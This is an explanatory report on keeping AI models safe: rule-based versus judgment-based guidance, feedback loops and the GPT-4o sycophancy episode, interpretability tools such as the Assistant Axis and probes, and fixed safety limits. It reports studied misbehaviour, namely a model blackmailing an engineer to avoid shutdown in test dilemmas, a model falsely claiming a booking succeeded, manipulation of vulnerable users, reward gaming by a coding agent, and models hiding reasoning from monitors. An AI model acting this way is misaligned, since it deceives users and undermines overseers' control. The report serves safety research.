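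Anthropic's guidance, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, more openly relies on judgment, generally preferring it and good values to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does include. It gives the example of a rule to "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". If Anthropic trained Claude to follow this rule even when doing so wasn't in the person's interest, the document warns, Claude might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person. *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. It also argues that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

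Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec overlap a great deal. The constitution contains absolute prohibitions, and the Model Spec calls for judgment where instructions don't cover a case. They differ mainly in what the model should rely on when the guidance is unclear. OpenAI emphasizes what people intend and who has authority, whereas Anthropic puts more weight on the model's character. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described, so neither document is evidence of how a chatbot will actually behave.

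### Rules or trained judgment?

Askell and colleagues mostly prefer judgment to rules, but they set out the case for rules fairly. Rules make behaviour predictable, violations easy to identify, and the model harder for users to talk into something harmful. They are most useful when mistakes are very costly or when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough. A suicidal crisis late in a long conversation seems to meet both conditions. But a rule covers only the situations its author thought of, and following it rigidly can defeat its purpose.

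But a rule that a developer trains into a model can fail in the same way as judgment, because the model can stop following it no matter how the rule is worded. Referring people to a hotline was already close to a firm rule in ChatGPT, yet OpenAI used it in August 2025 as its example of a safeguard that can lapse after many messages.

The best evidence on what carries over to new situations comes from AI agents, not support conversations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an agent could pursue its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

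Training the model on about 10,000 dilemmas in which the assistant did the right thing reduced misbehaviour only to 15%, even though these dilemmas closely resembled the test. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

They then trained the model on examples much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice without having to resist temptation itself. This worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also improved the model's results on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour, which training on the test-like examples had not done. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Claude didn't first rewrite the answers to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour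 rate was 19%.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles the models should follow, then gave them identical examples of good behaviour. The models could end up with different values depending on which documents they were trained on, so examples alone don't determine what a model learns from them.

These results support teaching reasons, but they don't show that judgment is better than rules. Kutasov and colleagues compared examples with and without explanations, and a well-explained rule might carry over to new situations just as well. They also warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that the methods may work less well on more capable models. Blackmail in a short story is very different from the two-hundredth message of a lonely person's conversation. A more relevant experiment would train one model to follow a firm rule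 about distress and another on the reasons behind the rule, then compare them in long conversations about kinds of distress absent from their training.

For now, firm rules, such as never giving instructions for suicide, seem best for a few severe and recognizable cases. A rule requiring a referral whenever someone is sad is harder to defend, because it would apply to many people who only wanted to talk.

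## Do feedback loops repair these failures or spread them?

When someone corrects an AI system, the correction can affect later cases as well as the current one. This is a feedback loop, in which people's reactions to a system's output change what it does next. Whether the loop makes the system safer depends on what people notice and how developers use their reactions.

### Three loops at different speeds

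In the fastest feedback loop, a person corrects the system during a session. For example, a developer tells a coding agent to explain some code without editing it, and the agent stops editing. The correction works immediately but usually lasts only until the session ends. Some robots can now retain corrections for longer. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), a person takes over from a robot and describes the problem in words. A model then proposes and tests explanations for the correction, and the result guides the robot in later runs without retraining.

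In a slower loop, developers collect logged cases in which people took over, add them to the training data and retrain the system. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) points out that the improvement takes effect only after the next round of training. Until then, the robot can keep making the same mistake.

Developers can also retrain a model on users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up, or on signs of satisfaction. This is often the slowest loop, but Cursor, a company that trains its coding agent Composer on users' reactions, ships a new version every five hours, according to daily.dev. A rating contains less information than a takeover because it shows whether somebody liked the result but not what the system should have done. It can also do more damage, because an error learned in retraining reaches everyone who uses the next version, while a bad correction within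 a session usually affects one user.

### How small errors compound

The best theoretical case for feedback comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions. Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a good driver, who nearly always stays in the middle of the lane. If the car makes a small mistake and drifts towards the edge, the recordings contain few examples of steering back, so the car is likely to make another mistake and move even further from anything the driver did.

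Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how fast such errors can grow. If the system errs with probability ε in situations the expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 mistakes, which allows every step to be wrong.

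Actual results can be much better than the bound. Suppose the car has a 1% chance of leaving the lane at each step and gets everything wrong after that. It would average about 37 wrong steps out of 100. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a second mistake can cancel the first, and the average there is about 29. Both figures are far higher than the one wrong step in 100 that a 1% error rate would produce if mistakes didn't affect later steps.

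Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train the system on the expert's own runs.
2. Let the system act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The expert's answers now cover the edge of the lane as well as the middle. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant. The term u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can undo a mistake and add only one step's cost, u is 1.

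| Expected mistakes with a 1% error rate | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound for plain imitation, T²ε | 1 | 100 |
| Example in which the car never recovers | 0.5 | 37 |
| Upper bound for DAgger with u = 1, without the constant | 0.1 | 1 |

The last row depends on several assumptions. If a mistake is hard to undo, u may be 10, and the bound for 100 steps rises to 10. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. For example, if an agent deletes the only copy of a file, no expert can recover it. The number of training rounds grows roughly in proportion to u times T, and an expert has to be available to label whatever situations come up.

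In the bound for plain imitation, the 1% is the error rate in the expert's situations, but in the bound for DAgger it is the rate in the situations the system itself reaches. These are more varied, so 1% may be harder to achieve.

Quadratic growth is a risk of plain imitation, but it isn't inevitable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain imitation can also achieve linear growth if the training loss is suitable, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model uses the same rule at every step and can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. Under these conditions, asking the expert for corrections gives no general advantage. Foster and colleagues still expect corrections to help in practice, and think the theory's assumptions are too coarse to show why.

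### Learning from takeovers

Labeling every step is tedious, so robot developers usually let an operator watch and take control when necessary. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), the system stores a record of the robot's last five seconds. An operator who expects a failure picks a point within those five seconds to correct from, and the operator's commands become training data. In other designs, the robot requests the takeover, so people don't have to watch continuously. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) treats the timing of these requests as a central problem.

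*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested learning from takeovers on robots that folded clothes, arranged flowers, plugged in a phone charger, assembled a stool and packed phones into boxes. After training on human demonstrations alone, the robots succeeded in 36.3% of trials on average. Learning from takeovers raised this to 81.0%, about the same as the success rate of six people operating the robots by remote control.

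Training on more takeovers didn't always help. On the three harder tasks, training on takeovers from a single robot could leave the system worse than before, perhaps because it adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. With larger fleets, results levelled off on two tasks and declined on a third, possibly because people could not watch so many robots properly.

The researchers then stopped collecting corrections. Operators only reset the scene and marked each run as a success or failure. Software compared the last few seconds before each failure with earlier successes, then trained the robots more heavily on the successful moments that looked similar. Average success rose to 97.3%. For packing phones, the improvement took a fleet of 96 robots, and training with eight made performance worse. All the tests used the same tasks and model of robot as the training, so they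 show that feedback can make planned work more reliable but provide little evidence about unplanned situations.

Takeovers also vary in quality. *ROVE* (2026), which studies humanoid robots, treats takeovers as mixed-quality data because the robots are hard to control remotely. It cites work in which a mismatch between the operator's pose and the robot's caused sudden jumps. A developer who trains a robot to copy every takeover will also train it to copy these jumps.

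For coding agents, a stronger model can serve as the expert. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, let a small model and a larger one take turns on real software problems. They recorded what the larger model would have done at every turn, then trained the small one on those answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing software bugs, two small models trained this way solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems, each almost four percentage points more than with the best alternative training method. Unlike a human expert, who may get bored, a model can label every turn, but it may share the small model's blind spots, and it lacks the user's own knowledge of what they wanted.

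### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT praised virtually any idea and that users complained it supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

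OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

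The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially thought the combination may have caused the problem. OpenAI didn't report a test that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of the evaluations it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had just become a training signal, so it was poorly suited to revealing that the ratings were misleading. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it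 anyway because the user data was positive, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a fault that lasted a few days could affect a great many conversations.

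OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, consider trials with volunteers who want to give detailed feedback, and announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

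*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had already found sycophancy in five AI assistants and traced part of it to human ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on user feedback can lead to deception as well as flattery. The researchers trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

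In another scenario, simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from hints in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with these users. Additional safety training and filtering by another model worked in some cases but produced subtler manipulation in others. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, so the study shows that training on ratings can produce manipulation, but not how often it does.

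### When people learn the system's bias

Feedback also changes people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and its output was "more sad" 65% of the time. A new group of participants answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the classifier. While working with it, they judged each set of faces before seeing its output, so they weren't simply copying it. Even so, the share of these judgments that were "more sad" rose to 56.3% on average, and to 61.4% in the last block of trials.

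The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers it was trained on were noisy. If a model can't predict which groups people will call sad, it makes the fewest errors by always choosing the more common answer. When the researchers trained the classifier on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it classified every group as "more sad". When they used accurate labels with the same small bias, the classifier's bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

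Replacing the classifier with people produced no such increase, partly because the human answers were less biased. People also changed their answer more often after a disagreement with the AI (33% of the time) than with another person (11%). Some of the AI's influence came from its label, since participants who believed that the AI was a person picked up less of its bias.

The same process can improve people's judgment. In a task about moving dots, working with an accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. But they underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them.

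Glickman and Sharot followed the bias from people to the AI and then to other people. They did not retrain the AI on the second group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing. They also didn't test how long the bias lasts after people stop using the AI.

### Errors that nobody flags

Logged interventions lack some outcomes, and collecting more data of the same kind won't supply them. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates this with bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them. The judge's decisions therefore determine which cases have an outcome, and those cases aren't a random sample. A model trained on them has to extrapolate to the rest, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that it may do so wrongly. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems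 when humans make the decisions*, describes this as a core problem in testing AI for decisions that people currently make.

When people oversee a system, the errors they overlook go unlabeled. Suppose a coding agent proposes 50 harmful actions and reviewers reject 13.6% of them, the share that testers caught in Anthropic's planted-command study. The reviewers would reject about 7 and approve about 43. If the agent learns only from the rejections, it learns nothing about the 43 that were approved. If the developer treats approval as a sign of success, training makes the agent more likely to repeat them.

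The usual measure of progress can also mislead. If retraining eliminates exactly the errors that reviewers noticed, rejections of harmful actions fall from 7 to zero, and the agent looks perfect even though 86% of the harmful actions remain.

Developers can create a similar gap when they decide which data to discard. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. An agent may therefore ask for help even when it understands what the user wants.

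Mitchell and colleagues argue that tired overseers can make these failures worse. Someone with approval fatigue may accept any plan that reads smoothly, including one that an alert person might study and refuse. If developers count every approval as success, training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next reviewer less careful, and that reviewer's approvals also become training data.

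Nobody seems to have measured this whole loop. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and report no data on it, but there is evidence for parts of it. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and Williams and colleagues' simulations show that training can teach a model to exploit what raters don't see. Researchers could test the loop directly by training one copy of an agent on approvals from the start of reviewers' sessions and another on approvals from the end, then comparing how many of each copy's errors fresh reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue.

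### When feedback helps

Feedback is more useful when the people giving it can see what happened. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested this with a small language model that shopped in a simulated online store by day. Each night, the model trained on the attempts a judge accepted. When the judge based its decisions on the true outcome, the model's test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

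Kongsilp also tried a judge that read only the simulated customers' reactions. Some customers thanked the model warmly for trying and left without buying anything, and the judge counted this as success. Three of five runs fell to scores of 0 to 3 after a first night that included one to three lessons from these false successes. A stricter judge, which first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, kept four of five runs at 53 to 60 for two weeks. But it accepted few lessons, and by day 60 those four had dropped to between 9 and 22.

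In a customer-service simulation, customers could not see whether the agent had carried out their request. The strict judge interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Interpreting ratings better can't supply information that the rater never had. Real users of larger models may behave differently, but evidence from real conversations is mixed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of users' complaints as a training signal helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

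Developers also need to check cases that nobody flagged. In the example of 1,000 actions, a careful audit of 200 randomly chosen approvals would find about nine harmful ones, more than the seven that reviewers rejected in the whole log. Because the sample is random, developers can also use it to estimate how many errors remain. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) uses a similar idea in training, where a stronger model takes over from the agent at random turns. But random checks are inefficient for very rare errors. If one approval in 10,000 is disastrous, an audit of 200 has only about a 2% chance of including one, so developers should check high-stakes actions more often.

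Finally, some results become clear only later. A developer may approve a code change on Monday and find on Thursday that it broke something. A training signal collected on Thursday would count the change as a failure. Cursor already measures whether users keep its agent's edits, which is harder to influence with flattery than a thumbs-up rating.

Waiting for outcomes slows the feedback loop, and a late outcome may have other causes. Some uses may have no outcome to observe. A chatbot company can ask people a month later whether a conversation about grief helped them, but those who reply won't be a random sample of those who had such a conversation.

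## What does looking inside the model add?

A company that asks people a month later whether a chatbot helped them learns the answer too late to change the conversation. A model's internal activity, which interpretability research tries to make sense of, is available while the model is still writing. Developers and monitoring software read this activity directly, and users normally never see it. Interpretability tools therefore differ from the explanations that some products show users, which didn't make people more accurate in Liu and colleagues' test with unfamiliar defendants.

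A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that many properties, such as whether a model is about to refuse a request, correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these lists. A direction is also a list of numbers, so software can measure how far the activations lie along it by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The total is called the projection.

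### Finding the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used projections to study persona drift away from a model's trained character, which developers call the Assistant. They studied three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers asked each model to play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each character had five instructions, and the model answered 240 questions under each instruction, giving 1,200 responses per character. Another model filtered out responses that didn't fit the role. The researchers then averaged the activations for each character and for the model answering as itself.

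Lu and colleagues next looked for the directions along which the characters differed most. In all three models, roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end of the main direction, and ghosts, bards and hermits were at the other. The roles' positions were very similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92, and the ordinary Assistant was almost at the end of the range. They therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations of the ordinary Assistant minus the average activations of all the fully played characters.

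The researchers pushed the models' activations along the axis to check that it influences behaviour. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that a lab at Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing the models towards the Assistant made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a villainous role.

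### Which conversations cause drift

The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. All three models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with coding and writing, but drifted away in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, even though nobody was trying to make them misbehave.

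In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but began to agree as its projection fell. When the user said their family was worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

The drift depended more on the subject than on the length of the conversation. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model could also return to its normal range. Qwen, playing a broker of inside information, did so after several ordinary how-to questions, and then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts. Drift may be one reason ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations, but the study didn't include ChatGPT, and its results don't suggest that length alone is the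 cause.

Models that drifted from the Assistant were also more likely to give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues started conversations with a role and a harmless question, then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied with the harmful request (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Models near the Assistant end very rarely complied. When models were far from that end, the character they played also mattered. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far away, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

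### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum for the projection. At each chosen layer, the software replaces the activations h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is the minimum. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 10. If the projection is 14, the second term is zero and nothing changes. If it is 7, the software adds 3v, which raises the projection to 10. The rest of the activations, which carry most of the content of the reply, stay the same.

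The researchers set the minimum near the typical value for the ordinary Assistant and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it with 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a harmful role. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, gives a lower figure of roughly 50% in its summary of the study.

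Without capping, prompts of this kind produced harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time, so after a 60% reduction, roughly a quarter to a third would still produce them. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the minimum using results from these tests, so the figures may somewhat overstate the benefit.

The evidence for emotional conversations is weaker. The researchers replayed a few conversations with the same user messages and capping switched on. Qwen then stopped encouraging the user's delusions, and in two other conversations the capped models suggested seeking contact with other people. But a real person would have reacted to the new replies, perhaps by pushing harder. The models were also much less capable than the leading ones and ran without reasoning, so the results may not apply to commercial chatbots.

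### An early warning

The Assistant Axis looks well suited to unplanned use because it doesn't require a list of things that can go wrong. The developer records the model's activations while it acts as the Assistant and as a range of other characters, and can then watch for departures from the Assistant, whatever causes them. In the role experiment, the model's first reply answered a harmless question, but the reply's position on the axis still helped to predict what the model would do next. This suggests that a departure can appear before the output looks wrong.

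It is less clear how much of this warning requires looking inside the model. In the role experiment, software that read the text would have detected the instruction to play a demon. In the simulated conversations, the researchers could predict most of the model's position from the user's latest message, using a small text model with no access to the activations. A fair test would compare the axis with a monitor that reads only the conversation, and record the turn at which each raises an alarm.

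The axis shares a weakness with detectors that flag an image because it is far from the training data. Something can be far from normal without being dangerous, as the angel and the demon illustrate. A novelist who asks for a ghost's voice will move the model a long way from the Assistant and may be happy with the result. Capping seems most likely to do damage in fiction and role-play, which none of the four capability tests measured.

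### In character and still wrong

A model can make serious mistakes while staying in character. Coding conversations caused little drift in Lu and colleagues' simulations, but coding agents can rewrite files they were asked to explain, or delete the only copy of a password. An agent might do either while still acting like a helpful, professional assistant. The axis probably wouldn't flag a confident wrong answer about a chart, since the Assistant normally answers factual questions.

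The trained character can itself be flawed. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users. If a developer had measured the axis on the updated model, the baseline would have included the flattery, and capping might have preserved it. Lu and colleagues distinguish building a good character from keeping the model close to it. They also leave open how a model should reply to a vulnerable person, so developers can't use their method to decide whether a chatbot should mention a therapist to someone who asked it not to.

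### Probes on unfamiliar data

Developers usually look for a specific problem, such as a wrong answer or a request for help with a cyberattack, by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. They collect labelled examples, record the model's activations for each and train the probe to predict the label. Running the probe adds very little computation, because the model has to produce the activations anyway.

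A probe may learn something that merely correlates with the label. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that probes meant to recognize true statements failed on sentences containing a negation. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language learners' proficiency performed 37.9% worse on new data, apparently because they had picked up on language and topic.

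Researchers disagreed in 2025 about how common such failures are, partly because they tested different probes on different kinds of shift. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict when a model's answers were unreliable, then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data. They scored each probe by discarding the answers it predicted were least reliable and measuring the quality of the rest. A score of 1 means this worked as well as discarding the answers that were actually worst, and 0 means it worked no better than discarding at random.

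The table gives the scores of one of the more robust probes, which read a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The last row uses the probability that the model assigned to its own answer instead of a probe.

| What the probe was trained on | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, some for the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
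| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No probe | 0.57 | −0.01 |

For short answers, the probe beat the model's own probability only on familiar data. For long answers, where that probability was useless, the probe helped on familiar data but was close to chance on everything else. This drop was smaller when a language model graded the answers, so the automatic score the researchers mainly used may explain part of it.

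Stacey and colleagues found that a probe trained on the new data could work well, because the activations still contained information about which answers were right, but in a different form. A developer can therefore repair a probe after a shift, but only with labelled cases from the new conditions. Recalibrating a model's confidence also requires such cases. Choices such as which layer to read made little difference on familiar data but a large difference on unfamiliar data, so a developer who tests only on familiar data cannot tell which design is more robust.

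Some probes still work when the inputs change. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied mistakes in which a model mixes up which details in a text belong together. In all six models tested, a probe trained once and never updated remained better than the model's own confidence at detecting these mistakes when the researchers introduced new vocabulary, new filler text or more distracting material. However, the task was narrow and they changed only one of these at a time, whereas a real change in use would probably alter several at once.

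*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that Google's engineers built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One reason is that they averaged scores across all tokens, which dilutes a few high scores in a long prompt. Suppose 20 suspicious tokens score 5 each and all the others score 0. The average is 0.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens but only 0.005 in a prompt of 20,000. The engineers had more success when they used the highest-scoring tokens instead and trained on more varied data. This worked because they knew to expect long prompts. The probes still did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

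### Who acts on the signal?

According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute, monitoring can trigger either automated safeguards or human review. Capping is an automated safeguard, so it doesn't need anyone's attention. If a false alarm triggers it, the novelist's ghost becomes a bit bland, which is easy to tolerate.

Google's system accepts the probe's result when the score is very high or very low and sends the other prompts, about 8%, to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the engineers' tests, this combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though with wide margins of error, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The system has the same weakness as a robot that asks for help only when its confidence is low, because an unfamiliar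 attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches Flash.

Human review is harder to arrange. A reviewer can't judge anything from a projection of 7 instead of 10, so they would have to read the conversation, which may be private. The organisation that knows most about the users may also lack access to the signal. For example, a clinic that builds a service on a commercial model usually can't read the model's activations and depends on the developer to monitor them.

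### Turning activity into text

A reviewer could do more with a written explanation than with a number. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a method for producing such explanations. One copy of a model turns a set of activations into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to contain information about what the model was processing.

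Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the texts revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. However, nobody knows what the activations mean, so nobody can check a text against the truth. Instead, as *natural language autoencoders* explains, Anthropic treats a text as good if the activations can be accurately reconstructed from it. A text could pass that test and still contain a false detail, so the researchers confirmed their audit findings by other methods.

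Such tools have become more central to Anthropic's research. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

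One reason to look inside a model is that what it writes may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations directly. Translating activations into text has gone better than full explanation, but the team doesn't consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they have to supplement other safeguards, including the monitors of written reasoning that Lindsey expects to get weaker.

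## What do fixed limits and automatic monitors add?

Fixed limits and automatic monitors work without anyone interpreting what a model is processing. A fixed limit is a restriction that engineers build into the system around the model, and it holds whatever the model outputs. An automatic monitor is software that checks inputs, actions or results and raises an alarm or blocks an action. A limit can come with a mathematical guarantee, but only against a danger that someone has defined precisely. A monitor can detect vaguer dangers, such as an agent doing more than the user wanted, but it misses some and raises false alarms.

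### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers often want to use a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify, such as a neural network. The Simplex architecture lets them do this by adding a simple controller that they trust. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how it works. The primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, normally runs the machine. A backup controller can carry out a simple manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt. Before each command takes effect, the software does the following:

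1. It predicts the state the machine would reach if it obeyed the primary controller.
2. It checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe from there.
3. If so, it passes the command on. If not, the backup takes over.

The software has to check whether a violation can still be prevented, as well as whether one has already happened. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. It hasn't hit the wall, but no brakes can stop it in time. The software therefore has to keep the car in states from which the backup can prevent a violation at all later times. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls these the recoverable states.

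For a car driving straight at a wall, the recoverable states are easy to calculate. A car with speed v and braking strength a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 900/12 = 75 metres. If the controller sends ten commands a second, the car moves 3 metres between commands. At 80 metres from the wall, the software allows a command to hold the speed because the car will still have 77 metres left. At 77 metres, the same command would leave only 74, so the software brakes instead and the car stops 2 metres short of the wall.

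If the car starts in a recoverable state, every command that passes the check leaves it in another recoverable state, and so does braking. The car therefore never hits the wall, no matter what the primary controller commands. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof gets no harder as the primary controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. This is useful for a model that its developer retrains often, since each new version may behave differently.

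However, the guarantee depends on the engineers' description of the car and the road. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, so it would need 225 metres to stop. If the software is set for a dry road, it starts braking at 77 metres and the car hits the wall at about 24 metres per second. Engineers could assume ice everywhere, but then the car would brake 225 metres from every obstacle, even on dry roads. A fixed limit protects against anything the controller does, but it can fail when unplanned conditions violate the assumptions behind it.

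*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that the guarantee also requires the backup controller and the switching logic to work correctly in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can void it.

The backup doesn't need to be as trustworthy as the original design required. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) explores a version in which engineers don't verify the backup in advance. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this can work if the software simulates each escape plan the backup proposes and keeps the most recent one that passed. If the next proposal fails, the machine follows the plan it already has.

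### Pulling up before the ground

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity above the Arizona desert. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warned about the altitude, and the instructor radioed three times, but the pilot couldn't respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

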